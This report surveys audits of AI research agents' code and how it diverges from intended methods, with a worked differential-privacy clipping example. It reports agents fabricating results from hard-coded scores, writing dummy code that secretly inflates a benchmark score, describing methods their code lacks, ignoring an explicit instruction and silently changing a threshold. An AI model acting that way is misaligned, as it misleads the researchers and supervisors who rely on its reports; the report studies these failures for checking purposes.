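# Reliability of AI-generated research code: how it departs from the intended method and how to check it

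## What it means for code to implement a method

Research code is software that runs a computational experiment. It loads data, applies a procedure to them and outputs the numbers that end up in a paper. Nearly every experiment in machine learning takes this form, as do many in economics, astronomy and biology. The procedure first exists as a method description, such as a plan, an equation or the method section of a paper. Somebody must then translate the description into instructions a computer can run, and anyone who relies on the numbers also relies on that translation.

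Language models now do much of the translation from method to code. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that takes a task in plain English, writes a program, runs it, reads any error messages and revises the program, over many steps and with little human input. A research agent also plans experiments, interprets results or writes papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system, rather than a human, select the next action in at least one stage of the research. Ordinary coding agents can do this with little extra software. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three of them received a topic and some short guidelines and produced 117 computer science papers, along with the experiments behind them.

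### From idea to report

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. The system generates an idea and an experimental plan, writes code for the plan, runs the code (repairing it when it crashes), and turns its notes and plots into a paper. Each step translates the output of the one before, so any step can introduce a divergence, meaning a difference that changes what the experiment tests. Two of the system's own papers show how this happens, though both came from models of 2024 or early 2025 and so illustrate the kinds of error better than the current error rate.

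One of the two papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. It proposed adding a penalty during training to push a neural network to build answers out of reusable parts. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the same system, prints the original plan, which was to test the idea on SCAN and COGS, two standard synthetic language datasets, and then on machine translation and on parsing questions. The finished paper reports experiments only on synthetic arithmetic expressions. Readers can see from the paper what the system tested, but a supervisor who had approved the plan would have received a different experiment.

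In the other paper, the code diverged from the plan. The paper was about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and the plan called for two parallel branches, one working on the original input and one on an enlarged version. According to Yamada and colleagues, the second branch used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input, so the enlarging layer in effect left the size unchanged. The code still ran, the error measure fell by 12.8% on one dataset, and the numbers in the paper's main table matched the logs exactly. But the improvement probably had a different cause from the one given in the paper. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the two branches may have learned to specialise.

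When the code and the run don't match, the cause is often which version of a script ran and when. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes a project in which Step 2 produces a data file that Step 8 uses. An agent later edits the Step 2 script without telling anyone, so the Step 8 result is out of date and the researcher does not know.

The report can also misdescribe the work. The diffusion paper named the wrong graphics processors and described an error that rose from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The workshop paper's unclear description of the penalty misled at least one reviewer. The code applied the penalty to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each incoming symbol), but the reviewer wrote that it acted on the hidden state, the network's running memory.

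Zhang and colleagues name two of these breaks. A plan/execution mismatch is an experiment that lacks components of the original idea, and a fabricated result is a number in the paper that does not match the output files. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI for Auto-Research* that an early error can grow as ideas become experiments and experiments become claims.

### An example: clipping before or after averaging

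A small case from privacy research makes it possible to follow one divergence in full. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient records and publish the model without revealing whose records it used. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for this situation. It limits how well anyone can tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, state the limit for any attack that guesses who was in the data:

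(TPR − δ) / FPR < e^ε

Here TPR is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, FPR is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake, and δ is a tiny allowance. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.21 the ratio stays below about 1.23, so the attack does hardly better than guessing, while at ε = 35 the bound is above 10^15 and gives no protection.

The usual way to train under this guarantee is DP-SGD, introduced in 2016. At each small step of training, every record in the current batch yields a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would best fit that record. Ordinary training averages these gradients and uses the average to update the model. DP-SGD first clips each gradient to a maximum size C, leaving smaller ones unchanged. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.

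Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, the model has one parameter, and three people have gradients of 10, 0.5 and −0.5. If we ignore the noise, the method clips the 10 to 1 and then averages to get (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.33. Code that averages first gets 3.33 and then clips that to 1.

| Gradients | Method: clip each, then average | Code: average, then clip |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
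| −10, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 0.8, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4, −1, −1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

Both versions run and train a working model, but the privacy guarantee holds only for the method. When each gradient is clipped separately, no single person can add more than 1 to the sum, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide anyone. In the swapped version, one extreme record can move the result across its whole range, as the first two rows of the table show. A bigger batch doesn't fix this. With 1,000 people, the method limits one person's contribution to the average to 0.001, while the swapped code still lets a sufficiently extreme record move the result from 1 to −1. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) gives the general bounds. Adding or removing one person changes a sum of individually clipped gradients by at most C, and a clipped aggregate by at most 2C. If the programmer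 divides the noise by the batch size in the swapped code, as is correct for the method, the noise is too small by a factor of twice the batch size.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested an implementation with this mistake. The implementation's claimed ε was 1.27, but an attack showed that the real value was above 35.

Ordinary output doesn't reveal the swapped order. When all the gradients are below 1 in magnitude, clipping changes nothing and the two orders agree (third row), so a test can detect the swap only if it includes a large gradient. The wrong version can even look better, because clipping an average only shortens the step, whereas clipping individual gradients can reverse it. In an example from *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, the gradients are 4, −1 and −1, and their true average is 0.67. The swapped code returns 0.67, and the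 correct method returns −0.33. Privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a person or agent who chooses between the two versions by accuracy has a reason to keep the broken one.

The mistake is also easier to write than the correct code. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), many libraries that compute gradients give no easy access to the gradient of a single example, and obtaining those gradients is the slowest part of training. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) reports that practitioners often make a similar mistake. They clip small groups of records to save memory but calculate the noise as if they had clipped each record individually, so they add only half the noise they need.

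### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who vouch for an experiment's code may mean any of four things:

- The code runs. It executes to the end without an error.
- The numbers come back on a rerun, exactly or within the expected random variation.
- The code implements the method. It is a faithful implementation, with no divergence from the method description.
- The experiment is a good test of the idea. Its outcome can actually tell whether the idea is right.

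Agents get the most feedback on whether code runs, because a crash produces an error message and a wrong formula usually does not. One version of The AI Scientist labels an experiment "non-buggy" if it executes and a second model finds no fault with the plots, but neither condition tests whether the code implements the intended method.

Code that runs may still fail to reproduce its original results. When Barnes's project is rerun from the start, Step 8 gives a different answer. A missing random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, has the same effect. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. So at least 11 of the 24 release their code but not the seeds or traces.

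A successful rerun is weak evidence that the code implements the method. The clearest documented case involves code written by people. Backpropagation Clipping, a 2022 variant of private training, came with official code that anyone could run on a standard set of handwritten digits. It reliably reached 98.9% accuracy, with a stated ε of 0.21. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the digits and another 100,000 on the digits plus one mislabelled image, and could tell the two groups apart much better than that ε should allow. The real ε was above 2.79. A mistaken division made the code account for the batch size twice, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. Correcting the error made the model markedly less accurate. Even Tramèr and colleagues confuse reproducing a result with implementing the method when, in their conclusion, they praise the released code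 because it "faithfully reproduces every aspect of the paper". The code reproduced the paper's accuracy but did not add the noise the method required.

An experiment can be uninformative even when the code implements the method faithfully. In the workshop paper on reusable parts, the code drew the training and test expressions at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates. About 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. Even if the code implemented the penalty exactly as described, the results would have been weak evidence about new expressions, because a model could answer more than half of the test from memory. The overlap is also a divergence from the method if the plan promised unseen expressions, but not if it asked only for two random samples. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the problem.

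The four properties are not strictly ordered. Two faithful runs of DP-SGD give slightly different models because the method adds random noise, so a small mismatch on a rerun does not show that the code is wrong. Forcing the numbers to match can even break the method's privacy guarantee. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* includes a test in which the guarantee failed because the noise could come from only 100 possible seeds. An official example for JAX, a widely used machine learning library, once contained a similar error, reusing one seed for several parts of the model.

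### What counts as a discrepancy

The most careful definition so far comes from *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a study of published papers and their code. It collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, using complaints that users had filed on code repositories and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work. Language models given the same papers and code found fewer than half of these mismatches. *SCICOQA* defines a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict in meaning between the published method and its implementation, such that the code does not faithfully reproduce the method. The conflict must change the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. The paper distinguishes three types of discrepancy.

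A *difference* occurs when the code follows different logic from the paper, such as clipping after averaging. In one of their cases, the paper scales and shifts a network's signals by two learned quantities, but the code first maps both quantities into the range from 0 to 1. Differences make up 55% of the real cases.

A *paper omission* is an important component of the code that the paper doesn't describe. An example would be DP-SGD code that discards the largest gradients before clipping when the paper never mentions that step.

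A *code omission* is a step in the paper that the code lacks, such as private training in which nobody ever adds the noise.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs, which they consider independent of the paper's scientific description. They also exclude mismatched default settings if a user can select the paper's values through a configuration file or the command line, and routine engineering such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid division by zero. They stress that many discrepancies have innocent causes. One person may have written the paper and another the code, the text may simplify for readability, or the code may have changed after the manuscript was finished.

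These exclusions suit a study of published papers, which aims to compare two documents. Someone deciding whether to believe an AI-run experiment needs a broader definition. The swapped clipping is a difference if the programmer misunderstood the method, and a bug if the programmer understood it but typed two lines in the wrong order. The output and the loss of privacy are the same either way. With an agent, there may be no way to tell which happened and little reason to care. Bugs are also a substantial category. *ScientistOne* (2026) sorted 95 mismatches between method and code in AI-written papers and classed 49 as incomplete or broken code.

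If the method specifies C = 1, a published repository that can run with that value is acceptable even if its default is C = 10. But an experiment is a single run, and if the agent launched it with the default, the reported result belongs to a different method. A checker can safely ignore only routine engineering, and only if it has no effect on what the experiment tests. A divergence is therefore any difference between the method description and the code as it ran that changes what the experiment tests, whatever its cause. It is a silent divergence if it raises no error and the agent does not report it. Errors that an agent hides on purpose are a separate and harder case. This report sets them aside, and *Beyond the Text* (2026), an audit of agent-written papers, does the same.

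### Human code, and what agents change

These problems predate AI. The best figure for human research code comes from a mass reproduction by Brodeur and colleagues, who reran and inspected recent studies from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in a quarter of them. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) notes that this count excludes minor problems such as missing packages and wrong file paths. In an experiment built into a programming test for job candidates, *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) found that people were almost 20% more likely to detect a coding error when it produced an unexpected result, so errors that produce the expected result are more likely to go unnoticed.

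Agents have this problem too, and the first difference is volume. Kong and colleagues cite a cost of about $15 per paper for The AI Scientist, and another system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Checking has not sped up to match. Barnes estimates that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is correct.

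Agents also write fluent reports whether or not the code works. Muddled writing used to be some warning of muddled work, but the diffusion paper shows how little that signal now helps. Its mathematical description was precise and its table was correct to the third decimal, even though a layer did not do its job.

When Tramèr and colleagues found the missing noise, they could take it to the people who had written the code, who confirmed the mistake and set about fixing it. When an agent wrote the code, there is often nobody who can explain a strange line. Barnes observes that neither the human nor the agent may remember where in the code the relevant functions are. The reasons for a particular choice are even harder to recover, unless somebody kept the method description and a full record of the session.

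## How often AI-written research code departs from the method

Several groups have checked the code behind agent-run experiments and counted how often it departs from the stated method. Their figures range from 5% of papers to every completed run. Some of that spread reflects real differences between agents, but much of it comes from what the auditors compared the code with: a plan the agent wrote before coding, a paper it wrote afterwards, a plan people gave it, or an expert's results.

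The earliest counts, from 2025, dealt with cruder failures than the 2026 audits, which mostly concern code that runs to the end. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that when Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist in 2025, five of twelve experiments failed to execute and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. MLR-Bench, also from 2025, scored agents on 201 open-ended machine learning research tasks, both stage by stage and from start to finish.

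### 117 papers and their plans

In Zhang and colleagues' ResearchArena experiment, three coding agents wrote 117 papers: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent worked on 13 topics, three times per topic, and produced 39 papers. Before coding, the agent had information about its hardware and time limit and wrote an experimental plan. Two of the researchers later reviewed every paper alongside its code, logs and result files.

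The count covers two kinds of mismatch. In a plan/execution mismatch, the code typically lacks a baseline (a rival method for comparison) that the plan names, or the agent never ran a planned ablation (a run with one component removed, to see whether it matters). Departures from the paper that followed the plan also count. In a paper/artifact mismatch, the finished paper reports numbers that differ from the logs and result files, or describes components and settings that the code does not have.

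| Agent | Plan/execution mismatch | Paper/artifact mismatch | Experiments planned per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.9% (7 papers) | 31% (12 papers) | 10.6 |
| Codex | 20.5% (8 papers) | 5% (2 papers) | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 33.3% (13 papers) | 77% (30 papers) | 13.2 |

Departures from the plan and misdescriptions of the files have to be counted separately, as Codex's results show. Eight of its papers departed from their plans but only two misdescribed the files, so at least six accurately described a changed experiment. A reader of those six papers would not be misled, though a supervisor who had approved the plan might be. Kimi Code showed the opposite pattern, with more than twice as many papers misdescribing the files as departing from the plan.

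Neither measure counts only divergences from the method. Plan/execution mismatch also includes experiments the agent skipped, which leave a gap in the evidence but don't make the rest of the code wrong. Paper/artifact mismatch also includes invented numbers. In one Kimi Code paper, on adapting vision models to new data, the files contained hard-coded benchmark scores, and the program produced each run's "results" by sampling around them, so there was no experiment to compare with the method. In another Kimi Code paper, on scheduling work across processors, the code did diverge from the method. The code for classifying tasks had bugs, and the result files recorded migrations where the paper's account of the method implied there should be none. In a simpler mismatch, a Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 benchmark programs when the files covered only 20.

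An agent that plans more experiments also has more chances to depart from its plan, and one that planned almost nothing could have a mismatch rate close to zero. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments per paper as Codex, and Zhang and colleagues think that it planned more than it could carry out. Codex's caution had a different drawback, as the auditors judged 41% of its papers underpowered (too narrow to support a conclusion, for example because they used a single small dataset), compared with 26% for Claude Code.

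The samples are small, too. Claude Code and Codex differ by one paper on plan/execution mismatch. With 39 papers, an observed rate of 17.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 33%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared review scores with and without access to the code. An automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to ICLR. When three agents reviewed all the papers with the code and logs available, the averages were 0.85 points lower for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code.

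Part of the drop probably came from the code exposing problems that the prose had hidden, but the reviewers changed as well as the evidence. The three agents differ widely in severity. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave them 5.69, so a different panel could have produced a much larger drop, or a rise. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* summarises a cleaner comparison by Luo and colleagues (2026). On a balanced set of cases, auditors who had only the manuscript were 53.7% accurate, barely better than chance, while access to the workflow files raised accuracy to 81.5%.

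More powerful hardware did not improve the papers' review scores. When Codex repeated the eight topics that need graphics processors, this time on faster H100 machines, its average score fell from about 4.5 to 4.26. Three topics improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to design experiments is the bottleneck. The comparison covers only one agent's review scores, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch rates changed.

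### When the paper comes after the code

*ScientistOne*, a paper by Google researchers, compares research agents' code with the papers the agents later wrote about it. The researchers tested five agents, including their own (also called ScientistOne), on five computer systems problems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers or spreading work evenly over processors. Each problem came with a fixed program for scoring solutions. Each agent attempted every problem three times, producing 15 papers per agent and 75 in all. All five agents used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

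The researchers tested what they call method-code alignment by having Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each paper's method section with the submitted code and judge whether they matched. It judged each paper several times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. A paper could leave out details, and only a fundamentally different algorithm was supposed to count as a mismatch. Separately, the researchers reran the submitted code to see whether it achieved the score reported in the paper. They excluded one of the five problems from this check because its score depends on the machine's speed.

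| System | Method section matches code | Rerun confirms the score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 | 11 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

DeepScientist's scores were almost always reproduced when its code was rerun, but two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one the code implemented.

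The 95 mismatches that the researchers sorted fall into three classes:

- **A missing or broken mechanism (49).** One AI-Researcher paper describes a search that starts from several different arrangements, while the code makes a single fixed pass.
- **A different algorithm (37).** A DeepScientist paper describes an evolutionary search, guided by a language model, over 27 generations. The code is an ordinary load balancer with no language model in it.
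- **Dummy code (9).** An AutoResearchClaw program returns an empty column ordering for a table while it secretly rearranges the values to raise its score.

Some of these discrepancies have more than one possible explanation. The DeepScientist paper may have confused how the agent found its program with what the program does. The dummy-code class also includes four findings about hidden settings that switch the program between several algorithms when the paper presents only one. The researchers thought these settings were apparently intended to mislead. But the settings are called CONDITION and ABLATION, and an honest programmer might choose those names for running comparisons and then forget to remove the settings, although the paper would still describe the program incorrectly.

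The 95 findings come from 25 papers, although the table implies that 36 were misaligned. The findings exclude one DeepScientist paper that, according to a footnote, the researchers could not cleanly classify. They also exclude all ten misaligned papers from AI Scientist-v2, because the audited code was a full experimental script and not just the solution. The findings are unevenly spread, with AutoResearchClaw accounting for 47 and ScientistOne's single misaligned paper for five. The classes therefore show which faults are common in papers that failed the check, but not how many papers overall describe a mechanism that their code lacks. A paper with one missing component could pass under the lenient rule and add nothing to the count.

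#### How a writer that never sees the code goes wrong

AutoResearchClaw had the worst alignment because of its design. It runs 23 stages in a fixed order. Stages 10 to 13 write the code, and stages 16 to 23 write the paper. The writing stages receive information about the experiments but not the logic of the program that produced the results, so the language model writing the method section invents an algorithm that suits the problem.

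In one case the task was to order database transactions so that they finish sooner. The paper presents a system called STAR with three innovations: it detects conflicts between transactions by encoding them as bits, it estimates how long an ordering will take with a quick formula instead of a full simulation, and it spaces the most contested transactions evenly. The submitted code has none of these. It tracks conflicts with standard Python sets, runs the full simulator at every step and groups certain transactions together. The reported score was 3,311 and reruns averaged 3,214, a difference of about 3%. The program does roughly as well as the paper reports, but anyone who adopted the bit encoding because of that score would be relying on an untested idea.

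In this kind of pipeline, the code comes first and the description departs from it, which still misleads a person who reads only the paper. But the alignment rate is weak evidence about whether an agent would have followed a method that a supervisor specified in advance. ScientistOne's writer, by contrast, receives the solution code and the logs, and a later step checks the writer's claims against the evidence.

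#### How far to trust the comparison

AI Scientist-v2 was designed to train neural networks, so the Google researchers had to rewrite its goals and 14 passages of its instructions before it produced valid solutions to these problems. They also added a step that chose the highest-scoring program as the official solution, but each run's paper described a program that a language model had chosen by other criteria. The two programs used different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the researchers did not regenerate the papers when they discovered this. At least some of the system's ten mismatches may therefore come from the researchers' changes, and they advise leaving the system out of comparisons on this measure.

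A second weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the code and the papers and then judged whether they agreed, and people verified only a sample of its verdicts. The audit's separate check for rule-breaking shows how unstable such verdicts can be. Three systems submitted code that used essentially the same trick, rearranging values between table columns to inflate the score. AI-Researcher's code received a majority of the five votes for rule-breaking, but DeepScientist's received two and ScientistOne's received one, so those two were recorded as clean.

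The researchers were also testing their own system against a standard they had designed it to meet. ScientistOne's lead over AI-Researcher, 14 papers out of 15 against 12, is too small to show that it is better. AutoResearchClaw's 3 is much too far below both to be due to chance, and the design of the pipeline explains the difference well.

### Clinical records and fruit flies

A supervisor will often care most about a different situation, in which a person fixes the method and an agent codes it. Wu, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested this on the records of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease of the retina at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A published analysis of the same data, with its code, served as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in three modes with different degrees of autonomy. In nine runs it wrote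 its own analysis plan and carried it out, and in nine more it received a plan from the investigators. (A further nine runs only proposed research questions.)

In their plan, the investigators told the agent to leave one variable, the number of injections, out of the main formula, and explained why. Eight of the nine runs finished, and the agent included the variable in all eight.

The same departure from the plan affected the results differently across the eight runs. The formula estimates a hazard ratio, which here is the factor by which the chance of reaching good vision at any given moment rises for every five extra letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start. The reference value is 1.434. Four runs gave values between 1.219 and 1.264, and the other four gave values between 1.430 and 1.436. Somebody who checked only the hazard ratio would have passed the last four programs,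 although they also did not follow an explicit instruction.

In one of the eight runs, the agent also used Python instead of R, the language of the reference analysis, and cut the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of the reference's 35,949. This bug made the model look better by raising its concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reversed the direction of another finding, and the agent confidently explained the paradoxical result.

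When the agent worked from its own plan, its most common error was using a strict inequality ("more than") where the reference included the boundary ("at least"). As a result, seven of nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, including all six runs in the two less autonomous modes. When the agent worked from the investigators' plan, which spelled out who was eligible, seven of the eight finished runs had the right number. The median times to each outcome were nearly identical across all 17 finished runs, so checking the medians would not have exposed the error.

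A good plan did not guarantee good code either. The most detailed plan the agent wrote in its most autonomous mode correctly excluded the number of injections, but the code for that plan included it.

This was a pilot study with one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. Repeated runs tended to repeat the same error, so the 18 analyses amount to fewer than 18 independent tests. The reference analysis also had flaws, including a failure to account for patients who contributed more than one record. Those flaws don't affect the central observation, that the agent put back a variable it had been told to omit, because comparing the plan with the formula is enough to establish it.

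*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on seven stages of an analysis of how controlling particular neurons with light changes the way fruit flies walk. An agent passed a stage if its output was close enough to the experts' output or, where labelled data existed, about as accurate. The researchers deliberately let the agents choose the algorithm in most stages. An agent could therefore fail a stage without departing from the intended method, or depart from it and still pass.

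The study still helps show when agents get a specified calculation right. In one stage, the researchers supplied equations for the quantities they wanted, such as features of each fly's movement, and nearly all trials passed. In another, the agents had to track the flies' bodies through video and devise their own way to check the tracking, and none of the 12 trials passed.

The agents did worse on longer tasks. Claude Code solved the final statistical comparison when it received that stage alone, but failed all three trials when it had to run the entire pipeline, even with written instructions for every stage. With correct inputs for the last stage, it passed two of three trials and Codex passed one of three. The agents also took shortcuts that they had not taken on the separate stages. Codex dropped data augmentation (training on artificially varied copies of the examples), which it had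 always used when its only task was to locate the flies' joints, and Claude Code trained its networks for fewer rounds. These shortcuts would be divergences if the method had called for augmentation or longer training.

Agents that could view images often plotted their intermediate results, as a scientist would. But in every task where agents did this, Horstmann and colleagues found more cases in which the agent picked an uninformative plot, missed the problem or explained it away than cases in which the plot led to a fix.

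AI agents can depart from the intended method even in a simple pipeline with every step specified in advance. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two agents searched simulated detector data for signals, and one changed the minimum signal-to-noise ratio without reporting it. The researchers noticed because they had defined the correct behaviour beforehand. They ran the pipeline only twice, which is too few runs to estimate how often such changes happen.

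### How to read a divergence rate

| Audit | Code compared with | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's earlier plan | Missing or changed experiments | 18% to 33% of papers, by agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's finished paper | Wrong numbers, settings or components | 5% to 77% of papers, by agent |
| *ScientistOne* | The agent's finished paper | A fundamentally different method | 7% to 80% of papers, by system |
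| Wu, Keane and colleagues | A plan written by people | Including an excluded variable | 8 of 8 finished runs |

An average of these rows would not describe any agent's performance on any task. The rate for Codex's 39 papers alone is 5% or 20.5%, depending on the definition. In the *ScientistOne* audit, the rate is 48% across all 75 papers, 43% excluding the ill-suited AI Scientist-v2, and 56% also excluding the researchers' own system. None of these figures should be compared with Brodeur and colleagues' finding of coding errors in a quarter of economics and political science studies, because those auditors were looking for errors in human code, not departures from a plan.

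The error rate depends as much on the unit being counted as on the definition of an error. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and an agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently. Its error rate is then 5% per step, but about 40% of its experiments (1 − 0.95^10) contain at least one error. This is one reason to expect higher error rates per paper from agents that attempt more steps.

Some published percentages come from cases that researchers chose because they were difficult. SciIntegrity-Bench found failures or flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs, all on tasks built around a dilemma about research integrity. Other audits combine several problems under one heading. *Beyond the Text*, for example, counts made-up datasets and exaggerated performance figures as inconsistencies between papers and code.

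Every rate also depends on whoever does the checking. If d is the true share of experiments with a divergence, r is the checker's recall (the share of real divergences it finds) and f is the share of sound experiments that it flags by mistake, then the checker will flag

r × d + f × (1 − d)

of all experiments. Take d = 20%, r = 50% and f = 10%. The checker flags 18%, which looks close to the truth, but it has missed half the real divergences and nearly half its alarms are false.

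False alarms are a practical problem for automated audits of research code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examines 20 of the flags an automated auditor raised on code that had passed the numerical tests in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. Some flags pointed to real divergences from the instructions. Others came from contradictions in the benchmark's instructions, or from tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. The flag rate also changed substantially with how the task described what the code was supposed to deliver.

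All the rates in the table come from models that were current in early 2026 and have since been replaced. None of these audits gives a divergence rate for the models of autumn 2026. The closest update is *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), an October benchmark that includes Codex with GPT-6 Astra. It grades the quality of each stage of a research project, and those grades cannot be converted into a share of experiments with divergences. The grades are also unstable, since the two runs listed for GPT-6 Astra score 47.5 and 100 on one measure. Better models may well make fewer mistakes on a task of a given size, but people also give them larger tasks.

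Anyone who needs a divergence rate for a current agent will have to measure it on their own kind of work. That means deciding beforehand what counts as a divergence, drawing a random sample of experiments and having someone competent read the code. Even if a reader who never misses a divergence finds none in 20 experiments, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

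## Stating the method: how gaps in the description become errors in the code

Some of the divergences those audits counted began in the description of the method. Suppose the hospital in the privacy example tells an agent to train the model "with gradients clipped at 1 and Gaussian noise added". Code that clips each patient's gradient separately fits that instruction, but so does code that averages the gradients and then clips the average, which loses the privacy guarantee. The agent has to choose between them, and the instruction doesn't require it to mention the choice.

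An agent can also make errors when the description is complete. It may write the common version of a technique where the method calls for an unusual one, or it may misread or ignore a clear instruction. It helps to know whether an error came from a gap in the description, because a supervisor can supply a missing detail, but more detail does little when the agent didn't follow an instruction it already had.

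### Choices the description leaves open

Published papers are useful for studying gaps in method descriptions because the original code shows what the text left out. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) took 48 economics and political science papers whose published results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods without the results, along with blank copies of its tables. Agents received this description and the data, and wrote Python programs to fill in the tables. The rules barred them from opening the paper, the results or the original code. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

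The study compared seven pairings of a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Many of the numbers in the tables are regression coefficients, which give the direction and size of an effect. GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode did best. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the original, and over 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the original value, the usual margin for statistical uncertainty. The same model in another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, got the sign right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent never produced. The best system produced 86% of all the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the total. Whole tables were harder to reproduce, and no system earned the top grade, for near-exact agreement, on more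 than about a quarter of its tables.

Some of the misses trace back to details that the papers never gave:

| Left open in the paper | Claude Code's choice | Choice of GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which number stands for Democrats in the data | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Which answer codes count as support for Democrats | A1 and A2 | A4 and A5 | A4 and A5 |
| Which version of a diagnostic statistic to report | A library's default | The Kleibergen-Paap version, rebuilt by hand | The Kleibergen-Paap version |

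None of these choices would crash a program. The guess of 100 was plausible, since 100 is the party code for Democrats in Voteview, a standard database of votes in the US Congress. An agent can also fill a gap by guessing correctly, so a good result doesn't show that the description was complete.

Kohler and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 compare the original code with the agents' code for each table that had scored poorly, and identify the source of each difference. The most common source was a mismatch between a paper and its own code, often because the paper described the method too loosely. The second most common was an agent's failure to follow the description, which accounted for a fairly small share of the differences for the strongest agents.

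That ranking is uncertain. When people checked 49 of the differences, they agreed with the named source in 33 cases, disagreed in 6 and could not decide in 10. Of another 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45% to the agent and the other 55% to loose papers, faulty extraction, missing data and everything else combined. The search also started from wrong numbers, so it would miss ignored instructions that barely changed the results, such as those in half of the eye-disease runs. The study shows that loose descriptions cause many errors, but not precisely how many more they cause than careless agents do.

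### The pull of familiar code

When a description leaves a gap, a language model tends to fill it with whatever usually goes there. DP-SGD, for example, clips each example's gradient separately, but ordinary training often clips the batch average, to stop one odd batch from changing the model too much. Code for ordinary clipping is much more common than code for DP-SGD, and the main machine learning libraries provide it ready-made. If an agent reads "clip the gradients" and writes the usual line, it will clip the average instead of each example's gradient.

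Kohler and colleagues describe a case from a study of why punishing corrupt officials is popular in China. The original analysis used an estimator built for a special kind of experiment to estimate how much of the effect ran through an intermediate step, such as a belief that the official is moral. According to the GPT-5.4 judge, all seven systems replaced this estimator with something simpler, such as an ordinary regression or a difference between group averages. The judge attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent, which it said had contradicted its instructions, and the other six to the paper, which it said had not described the estimator. All seven had worked from the same description, so it is hard to see how both verdicts could be right.

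Older experiments in which models had to rewrite pieces removed from working code help explain how an agent can manage without the method description. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built a benchmark called AutoExperiment from four machine learning papers and 85 functions in the papers' published code. The agent received the paper with its numerical results removed, the code with one or more functions missing, and the commands that run the experiments. It passed if every result was within 5% of the original code's result.

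With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, passed 36.5% of the tests. With two missing, it passed 9.6%, and with five missing, most models passed almost none. Independent errors in each function would explain most of this drop. If a model gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently, it gets two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time.

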